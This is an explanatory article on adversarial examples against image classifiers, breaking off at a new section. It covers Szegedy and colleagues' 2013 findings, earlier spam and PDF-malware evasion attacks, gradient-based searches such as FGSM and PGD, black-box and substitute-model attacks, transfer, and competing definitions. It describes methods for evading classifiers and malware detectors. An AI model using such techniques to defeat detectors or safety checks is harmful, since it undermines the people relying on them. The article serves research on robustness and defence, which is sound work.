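# Adversarial examples: the 2013 discovery, the problem of defining closeness, and why they matter for safety

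## What is an image classifier, and what does it mean to fool one?

An adversarial example is an input built to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known one began as a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each colour value in the photograph by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, too little for anyone to see. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, then labelled the picture a gibbon.

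The network's confidence also rose, from 57.7 percent for "panda" before the change to 99.3 percent for "gibbon" after it, according to *Introduction to Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), a set of University of Idaho lecture slides. Szegedy and another group of colleagues had reported the effect in deep networks in 2013, and researchers still disagree about how broadly to define "adversarial example".

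### Images, labels and training

A digital image is a list of numbers. Each number is a brightness, and every pixel in a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. An ordinary file stores each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so the values run from 0 to 1.

The research repeatedly uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat, truck and frog, and each photograph is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and a typical network receives each one as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers.

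A classifier is a function that maps such a list to a label. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the network first computes one score per class. The last step, the softmax function, raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, which gives every class a number between 0 and 1. These numbers add up to 1. The label is the class with the largest number, and that number is the confidence. A confidence of 99.3 percent does not necessarily mean a 99.3 percent chance of being right, as the panda example shows.

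The function's output for a given image depends on its parameters, θ, which are often millions of numbers set by training. In their MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) describe training as minimising a loss, L(θ, x, y), which is large when the output for image x fits badly with the correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90 percent and about 4.6 when it is 1 percent.

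The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, telling how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small way against its slope:

θ ← θ − η · ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

Here η is the step size and ∇θ is the gradient with respect to θ. The procedure then takes another batch of training images, recomputes the gradient and steps again, usually many thousands of times.

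After training, researchers measure the network's error on test images from the same source that they did not use in training. Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) dates the first human-level results on several such benchmarks to about 2013. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), a survey of published models, reports that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labels 99.5 percent of test images correctly.

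A low test error, though, describes average performance on images like the training images, not performance on inputs someone chooses on purpose. Goodfellow points out that such an input may be unlike anything in the training data, and that a person who has found one mistake can submit it again and again. More random testing doesn't help much with rare failures either. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Finding such an input requires a search within set limits.

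### How large is a change?

Call the clean image x and the perturbation δ, so that the network receives x + δ. A norm is a measure of the size of δ. Take an image of only four values and the perturbation δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0):

- The L0 norm is the number of values changed, here 2. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so that a pixel counts once even if all three of its values change.)
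- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, here 0.04.

The budget, ε, is the largest norm that a test allows. For CIFAR-10 the most common setting is an L∞ budget of 8/255, or eight grey levels on the file's scale. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and every value in the image can change by that much at once. Tests on ImageNet often use 4/255. The panda's budget was 0.007 on the scale that GoogLeNet uses internally, or one grey level. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that a classifier should ignore any smaller change, because an 8-bit file does not store differences that small.

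The choice of norm affects which perturbations count as small. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within an L∞ limit of 8/255, but the perturbation's L2 norm is (8/255) × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5 that researchers commonly use on the same images. An L2 limit of 0.5, in turn, allows a single value to change by half its range, which far exceeds the L∞ limit.

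Setting a limit, ε, on how much an image can be changed means that nobody has to check the results by eye. If ε is small enough that the clean image's label still holds, every perturbed version keeps that label, and a computer can score thousands of them. Goodfellow recommends this setup for basic research, but he also calls it a toy game and says it does not model real security problems.

### Searching for a perturbation

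If each value can change by up to eight grey levels in either direction, it has 17 possible settings (fewer near black or white). A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so there are up to 17 to the power 3,072 candidates, a number with about 3,780 digits. That is too many to try, and according to the MIT notes, adding random noise changes the label only a small fraction of the time.

The way round this is to reuse the machinery of training with the roles swapped. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. The search holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

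maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack needs the gradient with respect to the input, which is a list of slopes, one for each value in the image. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, calculates this gradient with little computation. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) gives the example of starting with a picture of an airplane, working out which direction of change raises the probability of "cat", and changing the picture slightly in that direction.

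Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the panda image with a single push. Their fast gradient sign method looks only at the sign of each slope and moves every value by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative. This is quick but crude, because it relies on the slopes at the clean image staying much the same all the way out to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps instead and recomputes the slopes after each one:

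x ← clip( x + α · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and "clip" returns any pixel value that has gone past the budget to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a value starts at 100, with a budget of eight levels and a step of two. If its slope stays positive, four steps take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so clipping returns it to 108. Other values in the image may still be changing. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 255.

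(The name is slightly off, since the procedure climbs the loss. It is descent on the loss with its sign reversed.)

Projected gradient descent became the standard search after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues examined how good its answers are in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The loss, as a function of the image, may have many separate peaks, and a search that only climbs will stop at the nearest one, even if another is higher. They took five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and ran the search on each from 100,000 random starting points within the budget. The runs ended at different peaks of very similar height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but they did not rule out isolated higher peaks that such methods cannot easily reach. The search can also be slow. A good estimate of a network's robustness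 may take thousands of steps, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

Another approach, which Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013, is to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, without fixing a budget beforehand.

### Which mistake, and how much access

The search described so far is untargeted, because any wrong label will do. It changes the image to increase the loss for the correct label. A targeted search instead changes the image to decrease the loss for one chosen wrong label, t. Which kind matters depends on what the attacker wants. In Goodfellow's example, an intruder at a door with face recognition gains nothing by being mistaken for a random stranger and has to pass for a particular person who is allowed to enter.

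All of this assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, and so has the network's parameters. Researchers call this full access, or the white-box setting. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the black-box setting as one where the attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system, though they may be able to send it inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box cases fall between the two, such as when the attacker knows a network's design but not its parameters. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" loosely, so it is worth checking what access a given paper allows.

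An attacker who doesn't know the parameters can still fool the classifier in two ways. The attacker can estimate the slopes by changing the input slightly and observing how the confidence changes. Some methods need only the final label, and NIST says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute network, use full access to it to find an adversarial example, and submit that example to the real target. This often works because adversarial examples made for one model tend to fool others, which researchers call transfer.

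Carlini and colleagues recommend testing defences against an attacker with full access to the network, even where no real attacker would have it. They borrow the rule from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. A network that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow.

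### Robust accuracy

For a given norm and budget, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly under every perturbation the budget allows. Leaving the image unchanged is always allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on clean images, but it can be much lower. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that a standard CIFAR-10 network had 94.78 percent clean accuracy but 0 percent robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. For every test image the network had labeled correctly, the search found a change of at most eight grey levels that made it wrong.

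Nobody can check every perturbation, as the definition requires, so researchers run several strong searches and count an image as robustly classified if all of them fail on it. Salvatore and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of four searches. The resulting figure is an upper bound, because a stronger search may succeed on some of the images counted as robustly classified.

That bound can be badly wrong, as happened with an early defence called defensive distillation. It trained a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, which cut the success rate of the searches then in use from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner wrote stronger searches that succeeded against it on 100 percent of the images they tried.

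A defence can also make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing any mistakes. OpenAI describes a hypothetical network that used to report "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and now reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture no longer alters the output, so the gradient is zero and the search has nothing to follow. But the network still mislabels every image it mislabelled before, and an attacker can find many of them using a substitute network. Carlini and colleagues therefore put little weight on off-the-shelf searches and ask researchers to design new ones against each defence.

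A proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label would give a lower bound instead. Such proofs exist for some networks and budgets, but they are much harder to obtain, and most published figures come from searches.

Those figures have risen, mainly through adversarial training, which is training the network on perturbed images with their correct labels. In 2017, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues was still 46 percent accurate under the strongest searches they tried. Of the models from 2018 to 2024 that Bunzel surveyed, the most robust at 8/255 reaches 75.28 percent. Its accuracy on clean images is 93.6 percent, about six points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

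## What did Szegedy and colleagues find in 2013?

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make the best image classifiers of the day give a wrong answer the researchers had chosen. They posted the first version of the paper on 21 December 2013. By then attackers had been fooling simpler models for about ten years, and a group in Italy and Germany had published a gradient-based method for doing so a few months earlier.

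### Spam, malware and the first gradient attacks

The early work was mostly about spam. *Adversarial Classification* (2004), by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the process generating the data doesn't react to the algorithm. Spammers do react, so the paper modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary.

Many filters of the time were linear. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0, "pills" adds 3, and "meeting", "agenda" and "regards" each subtract 1. A message that mentions pills scores 3, and the filter blocks it. With the other three words appended, it scores 0 and gets through. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tried this on two kinds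 of filter. A spammer with no feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked messages through by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could first send test messages needed about 30.

Biggio and Roli (2017) write in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, that attackers first altered the words that spam filters weighted most heavily. This kept the number of changes low and the message readable. Attackers had to preserve the meaning because people wouldn't buy anything from spam they couldn't read.

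Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool than linear ones. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then attacked it. Their most aggressive strategy got 0.025 percent of the malicious files past a nonlinear version, and they suspected that the classifier's complexity protected it. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and that the nonlinear version's resistance to it was no evidence that it would resist a better attack.

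The better one is *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published the same year by Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues (2013). They followed the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to its input to attack small neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. One target was a detector for malicious PDFs that counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file. Adding keywords to a PDF is easy, but removing them can break the file, so the attack only added them. When the detector was set to wrongly flag 0.5 percent of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got nearly every malicious file past a linear SVM.

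Neural networks looked much more robust at first, because their output was almost flat around many of the malicious files, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped almost immediately. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards regions with many legitimate files. This gave the search a direction, and far more files evaded detection.

They also tried images, starting with a handwritten 3 from MNIST. They altered it in 500 steps, each changing the picture by a total of 10 grey levels, until a linear SVM firmly labelled it a 7. The result barely resembled a 7, but anyone could see that the picture had been altered. They were not trying to hide the change, because someone smuggling malware past a detector wants the detector to be confidently wrong, and no person looks at the keyword counts.

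The same experiments contain early evidence of transfer. In one version, the attacker did not know the trained detector and had only 100 other files. The attacker used the detector to label these files, trained a surrogate on the labels and attacked the surrogate. The resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it. Biggio and Roli call this the first experiment to show transfer, "at least in a gray-box setting", meaning that the attacker still knew what kind of model the target was and which features it used.

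### A discovery left in a drawer

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group wanted to see what deep networks had learned to detect, so they searched for the smallest changes to a picture that would make a network label it differently. The altered pictures looked almost the same as the originals, although the group had expected the background or the shape of the object to change.

In an interview with Scale AI, *Christian Szegedy*, Szegedy says the discovery dates to 2011 and went unpublished for almost two years. He and his manager had planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he was "too lazy" to write it. Wojciech Zaremba then suggested a joint paper on various odd properties of networks. Some of the others dropped their contributions, and adversarial examples ended up filling most of the paper, although its title doesn't mention them.

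Goodfellow, one of the seven authors, says that he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. His earliest written record of the work is a 2012 e-mail from Yoshua Bengio. He describes the two groups' discoveries as concurrent and notes that the Biggio paper came out first. Biggio and Roli agree that the groups worked in parallel, but they object to the many later papers that date the whole field from 2014. Goodfellow (2016) gives them some support in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, where his timeline begins with the spam work of 2004.

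The deep-network result had the larger effect on machine learning. The ICLR conference accepted the paper in 2014. Ten years later, it made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences (ICLR, 2024).

### The networks and their units

Most of the measurements in the paper come from small fully connected networks trained on MNIST. A network computes its answer in layers of numbers called units. In a fully connected network, each unit depends on every unit in the previous layer. Szegedy and colleagues also trained a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The two large networks they used were AlexNet and QuocNet. AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the whole image. QuocNet had about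 a billion parameters and had learned from some 10 million unlabeled YouTube images.

The paper's first finding concerns what the units in a network represent and has little to do with adversarial examples. Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that gave it its highest values and looking for what they had in common. One AlexNet unit, for example, seemed to respond to white flowers. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions, which are sums of all the units in a layer with random weights. The top images again seemed to belong together, and for one direction they were dogs with brown heads. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of a whole layer and not in its single units. This conclusion depends on people looking at pictures and naming a theme. Shalizi (2014), in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*,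 slides for a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that people find themes even in random lists of words. Shalizi also asks how much people would read into an equally large set of random pictures, a comparison that Szegedy and colleagues did not make.

### Looking for the smallest change

The paper's other finding contradicts an assumption about smoothness. The assumption is that if a network correctly labels a picture x "dog", then for some small radius ε it should also give a high probability of "dog" to every picture x + r with ‖r‖ < ε, because a change that small cannot turn a dog into anything else. Many older methods, including SVMs with curved boundaries, rely on this. Generalising to almost identical pictures seemed easy, and people hoped that deep networks would also do something harder, such as recognising the same dog from another angle, where nearly every pixel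 differs.

To test it, the authors chose a wrong label l and looked for the shortest perturbation that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here f(x + r) is the label the network gives to the changed image, and m is the number of values in the image. The last condition keeps every value between black and white, so the result is still a valid image.

As it stands, the problem is too hard to solve. The label either is l or isn't, so the condition f(x + r) = l gives a search no slope to follow. They therefore replaced it with a penalty:

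minimise c·|r| + L(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The loss L is small when the network gives l a high probability, and the number c is the price of changing the image. If c is very large, the cheapest thing to do is nothing, and the picture keeps its label. If c is very small, the search changes the picture much more than it needs to. The authors ran the search for a series of values of c to find the smallest perturbation that still produced l. (They write that they wanted the smallest c that works. With the formula in this form it has to be the largest.)

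For each value of c, they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. L-BFGS also estimates the curvature from how the slope changed over the last several steps, which gives better directions and step lengths. The version they used keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1.

Like projected gradient descent, L-BFGS can miss the smallest perturbation and return a larger one. The distances in the paper are therefore upper bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The procedure also took a lot of computation, because every image needed a full search for each value of c. The single-step method behind the panda image, which came a year later, removed most of that computation.

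### Ostriches and digits

The search succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network. For AlexNet, they always used the target label "ostrich, Struthio camelus", and photographs of other things all received that label once altered. They chose the photographs to print at random and did not discard any of those chosen. For QuocNet, they trained a car detector on top of the network's last layer, and small changes to pictures of cars made the detector miss the cars.

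They measured the size of a change by its distortion, the square root of the average squared change per value:

distortion = √(Σ rᵢ² / n)

This is the L2 norm divided by √n, where n is the number of values. For AlexNet, the distortion averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, or about 1.7 grey levels when multiplied by 255. Szegedy and colleagues call such a perturbation imperceptible in the abstract of the conference version and "hardly perceptible" in their last revision, of 19 February 2014. They did not test either description on human viewers.

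The MNIST networks needed larger changes. The figures below are the average distortions at which the search reduced each network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Weight decay, shown in brackets, is a penalty on large parameters that keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely.

| MNIST network | Error on clean test images | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (weight decay 0.0001) | 7.4% | 0.062 |
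| Linear (weight decay 0.01) | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear (weight decay 1) | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 2.0% | 0.086 |

A distortion of 0.058 is about 15 grey levels, nine times the figure for AlexNet. On the plain black background of an MNIST digit, it can show as a faint pattern, though the digit stays easy to read. Part of the gap comes from how distortion is measured. An ImageNet picture has almost 200 times as many values as an MNIST digit, so a change of the same total length alters each value much less. The L2 length is about 1.6 for a distortion of 0.058 on MNIST and about 2.5 for 0.0065 on an image of AlexNet's size.

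The table also shows that strong weight decay increased the distortion needed to fool a linear classifier but did not eliminate adversarial examples. The classifier with a weight decay of 1 took more than twice as much distortion to fool as the one with weak weight decay, and it made almost three times as many mistakes on clean digits. All three linear classifiers could be fooled, so the effect does not require a deep network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy built on this a year later when they attributed adversarial examples to linearity.

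For comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise, random changes that follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still labelled 51 percent of them correctly. With perturbations of about 0.06 chosen to fool it, the network labelled none correctly.

Random noise is much weaker than a chosen perturbation because it is spread across many directions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it can move in 784 independent directions. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a total length of about √784 = 28, but it typically moves the image by only about 1 along any one direction fixed beforehand. A chosen perturbation with a distortion of 0.06 has a length of about 0.06 × 28 = 1.7, all of it along a direction that changes the answer. It therefore moves the image further in that direction than the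 noise typically does, although its total length is about a seventeenth of the noise's.

In November 2014 Shalizi wondered what adversarial examples would look like for other classifiers and suggested that someone try an SVM. Biggio and colleagues had done that more than a year earlier. Evidently, not everyone reading about deep networks knew about the work in computer security.

### Transfer to other networks

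A search tuned to one network's parameters might find only errors peculiar to that network. To check, Szegedy and colleagues tested the perturbed training images made for each MNIST network on all the others.

Many of the images also fooled the other networks, but the rates varied widely. Images made for the linear classifier with a weight decay of 0.01 caused error rates of 35.9 percent in the network with 100-unit layers and 27.3 percent in the one with 200-unit layers. Gaussian noise with the same distortion, 0.1, caused no errors in either. Images made for the linear classifier with the weakest weight decay had a distortion of only 0.062 and caused error rates of 2 and 3.9 percent in the same two networks. The autoencoder network was the hardest to fool. Images made for most of the other networks fooled it less than 10 percent of the time, though those made for the linear classifier with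 the strongest weight decay, which had a distortion of 0.14, fooled it 34.4 percent of the time.

All of these networks had learned from the same digits, however, and might have learned the same accidental patterns. For a stricter test, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. This time the researchers perturbed test images, which none of the three networks had seen in training.

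| Test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A (distortion 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, amplified to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, amplified to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, amplified to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
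| Gaussian noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the smallest distortion, transfer between the halves is weak. C misclassifies 5.9 percent of the images made for A, compared with 2.4 percent of images with noise of equal size and about 2 percent of clean test images. This is perhaps to be expected, because the search stops as soon as an image crosses A's boundary between two labels. If C's boundary is even slightly further out, the image won't reach it.

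The amplified images are much better evidence. Szegedy and colleagues kept the direction of each perturbation and lengthened it to a distortion of 0.1. C's error on the images made for A then rose to 43 percent, while noise of the same size still gave only 2.7 percent. C was trained on none of A's training images, so the direction that fools A cannot be just a quirk of A's parameters or of the particular digits it was trained on. The two networks must share a cause, either something about the task or something about the way such networks learn it.

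The formula printed for the lengthening doesn't fit these numbers. It reads

x + 0.1 · (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂

where x′ is the adversarial image. Dividing a perturbation by its L2 norm gives it a length of 1, so the formula produces a total length of 0.1. Spread over 784 pixels, that is a distortion of 0.1/28, or about 0.0036, which is less than one grey level and some 17 times weaker than the perturbations it is meant to strengthen. The error rates make sense only if the distortion really was 0.1. Most likely the authors divided by the root-mean-square size and wrote down the wrong norm, which leaves out a factor of 28.

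A more serious limit is that these tests used only small, fully connected networks and images of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues had no transfer results for convolutional networks on MNIST, and said only that their first look at AlexNet gave them reason to expect similar behaviour.

Goodfellow reproduces results from larger tests in 2016, in which researchers built each perturbation to fool four ImageNet networks at once and then tried it on a fifth. The fifth network's accuracy fell to between 0 and 6 percent, depending on which network they had held out. The perturbations measured about 17 grey levels, ten times the size of the ostrich changes, so strong transfer between large networks came with changes that are much easier to see. In 2026 it was still unclear how well such images fool commercial products.

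### Training on adversarial examples

If networks share these mistakes, correcting them in training might improve the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on a network with two 100-unit layers. They kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced a random part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training images. The network's error on clean test digits fell below 1.2 percent. A network of that size reached 1.6 percent with weight decay alone, and about 1.3 percent with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training.

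MNIST has 10,000 test images, so these figures correspond to roughly 120, 160 and 130 mistakes. The gain over weight decay is real, but the gain over dropout is only about ten images, which could be due to chance in which images were in the test set.

The training improved the network only when Szegedy and colleagues also made adversarial examples for the hidden layers, by perturbing a layer's output and training the layers above it on the result. Examples for the higher layers seemed to help more than changes to the image itself. The experiment therefore doesn't quite show that training on altered images improves accuracy, and the researchers called it preliminary.

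Szegedy and colleagues also reported the error on clean digits, but did not report whether a new search could still fool the retrained network. Shalizi suspected that the training might only move the adversarial examples elsewhere.

### How much can a network magnify a change?

Near the end of the paper, Szegedy and colleagues ask how a tiny change in the input can become a large change in the output. They use the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function can stretch distances. If the constant is L, moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L·d.

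A typical layer of AlexNet multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a vector b and sets every negative result to zero:

φ(x) = max(0, Wx + b)

When a layer processes two inputs, it adds the same vector b to both, so b cancels in the difference between their outputs. Setting negative numbers to zero can bring the outputs closer together but never push them further apart. Only W can increase the distance, by at most a factor equal to its largest singular value, which is computable. Multiplying these factors across the layers gives a limit for the whole network.

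For AlexNet's five convolutional layers the authors obtained limits of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for its three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4. They did not print the product:

2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 793,000

A small product would have guaranteed that no small perturbation could change the label. If the correct class leads every other class by 10 points in the scores before the softmax, a perturbation has to move the list of scores by a distance of at least 10/√2, or about 7, to change the label. With a limit of 793,000, no perturbation shorter than 7/793,000, or roughly 0.000009, can do that. This guarantee is valid but useless, because the perturbations that fool the network are far longer.

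However, a large product doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, as Szegedy and colleagues stress. Multiplying the layers' limits assumes that each layer receives exactly the change it stretches most, which may never happen. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two values by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer might do the reverse. Each layer has a limit of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. AlexNet's true constant could likewise be far below 793,000.

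Shalizi had a further reason for finding this explanation unpersuasive. The Lipschitz constant measures how steep the network is at its steepest point across all possible inputs, including inputs that look like nothing recognisable. Adversarial examples lie close to particular photographs, where the network may be much less steep. The limits also don't explain transfer, because two networks can both be steep but in different directions. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's limit during training.

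The calculation also shows that the mapping a network learns is continuous, because it has a finite Lipschitz constant, although Szegedy and colleagues call it "fairly discontinuous" in the abstract. The scores may climb very steeply, but only the label changes abruptly, when one score overtakes another.

### Pockets of low probability

The paper ends with a puzzle. Its best MNIST networks classified more than 98 percent of the test digits correctly, yet every digit the researchers tried had a misclassified image close to it. If such images are that close, the networks should misclassify ordinary test images more often.

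Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but dense, "much like the rational numbers". There is a fraction between any two numbers on a line, but a number drawn at random from the line has zero probability of being one. Similarly, they suggested, adversarial examples could sit in tiny pockets next to virtually every image, while a random test image almost never falls into one. Shalizi's reading group noted that this would be consistent with a low test error, because that error is an average over images weighted by their probability, and being wrong on all of such a set would not affect it. Shalizi implied that it would be hard to prove that such a set of "adversarial dogs" exists.

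"Dense" here can only mean that a mistake lies within some small distance of nearly every image. Mistakes are not literally dense in the way fractions are, because the scores are continuous. If "dog" is clearly ahead for some picture, it stays ahead for every picture close enough to it. Each confidently classified image therefore has a small region around it with no mistakes, whereas every stretch of the number line, however short, contains fractions.

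The noise experiments fit this looser version. Noise at 0.1 caused no errors in the two-layer networks on training digits, while chosen changes of about 0.06 fooled them every time, so a random step rarely lands on a mistake even when one is near. But the results would be the same if the mistakes filled large regions that begin a short way off in a few particular directions. The amplified images suggest large regions. When Szegedy and colleagues lengthened network A's perturbations by more than half, the network still got every image wrong, whereas an image in a tiny pocket should have come out on the other side. They wrote that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur and left the question to later research, which has since tested whether these mistakes are separate from ordinary ones.

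## What makes an input an adversarial example and not just a misclassified one?

In the 2013 experiments, an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units mislabelled about 150 of the 10,000 test digits. Nobody calls those digits adversarial examples, but it is hard to say why not. Goodfellow, who coined the term, said in 2018 that researchers had no standard definition and that usage had drifted since the first paper.

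The definitions in use combine some of four ingredients:

- an error, which presupposes some standard for the right answer
- a reference input, close to the erroneous one, that the model handles correctly
- a deliberate search for the error
- imperceptibility, meaning that people cannot see how the input differs from the reference

The photographs that AlexNet took for ostriches had all four. Later definitions drop one or more of them.

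### A small change to an input the model gets right

Szegedy and colleagues defined adversarial examples by how they made them. They took an image that the network classified correctly and used optimisation to find an imperceptible perturbation that made the network misclassify it. This narrow sense is still in use. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a February 2026 paper, describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input produced by a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one.

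"Imperceptible" is hard to write as a formula, so most technical work uses a budget instead. For a clean image x with correct label y, an adversarial example is then any x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y

This is called the norm-ball definition because the points within ε of x form a ball around it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found the same rules, stated or implied, in well over fifty papers on defences.

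The formula does not mention a search. If random noise within the budget happens to produce a wrong label, the result counts. Nor does it mention perception. According to Goodfellow, it is a common misconception that researchers keep ε small in order to hide the change. He would like it to be as large as it can be without invalidating the clean image's label. (Pixel distance is an unreliable guide to what people see and to what a picture shows.)

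Papers also differ on whether the network must classify the original input x correctly. In measurements of robust accuracy, an image that the network misclassified before any perturbation counts as a failure. Szegedy and colleagues' wording excludes such images, because the perturbation has no correct answer to change.

### An input designed to cause a mistake

In OpenAI's 2017 post, Goodfellow and five co-authors instead defined adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. This definition doesn't require a clean image, and the size of any change is irrelevant. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, adopted it. They explain that an input is adversarial because of who supplied it, and need not be special in any way itself.

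Goodfellow defended the definition on three grounds in 2018. The first was that usage had moved on from small changes, and his own example involved no change at all. He had used his phone to photograph an apple in a mesh bag, and a state-of-the-art vision model gave the picture a single tag, "material". His family could tell that it was fruit, and apple was their best guess. When he blurred the picture, the model tagged it "still life photography", so it could cope with pictures of this general kind, and he blamed the bag. He counts the photograph as an adversarial example because he went out of his way to find a setting that would fool the model. (Whether the model made a mistake is debatable. The bag is made of material, so the tag is unhelpful but not false.)

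He also wanted to measure mistakes against an absolute standard of correct behaviour. Human labels may be the best approximation to that standard, but optical illusions fool people, and ideally a machine would be harder to fool.

His last reason was practical. If only inputs that fooled the model counted, every model would have a 100 percent error rate on adversarial examples, making the rate useless for comparing defences. His definition also counts failed attempts. Researchers who use the norm-ball approach avoid the problem by reporting the share of clean images on which the search succeeds.

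If adversarial examples are defined by intent, they can't be identified from the image alone. If Goodfellow had photographed the apple for a recipe, the same file would be an ordinary misclassified picture. Defining them this way is reasonable in security, where it matters whether someone is trying to get past the system, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know what kinds of image a network gets wrong.

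The word "designed" is also vague. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. They found people doing roughly this for fun with Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Twitter users had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Someone arguably designed the dachshund picture, but the granola bar was an ordinary one, and Gilmer and colleagues present all three as successful attacks. If choosing an image counts as designing it, any test error becomes an adversarial example once someone uses it on purpose.

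### A disagreement between people and machines

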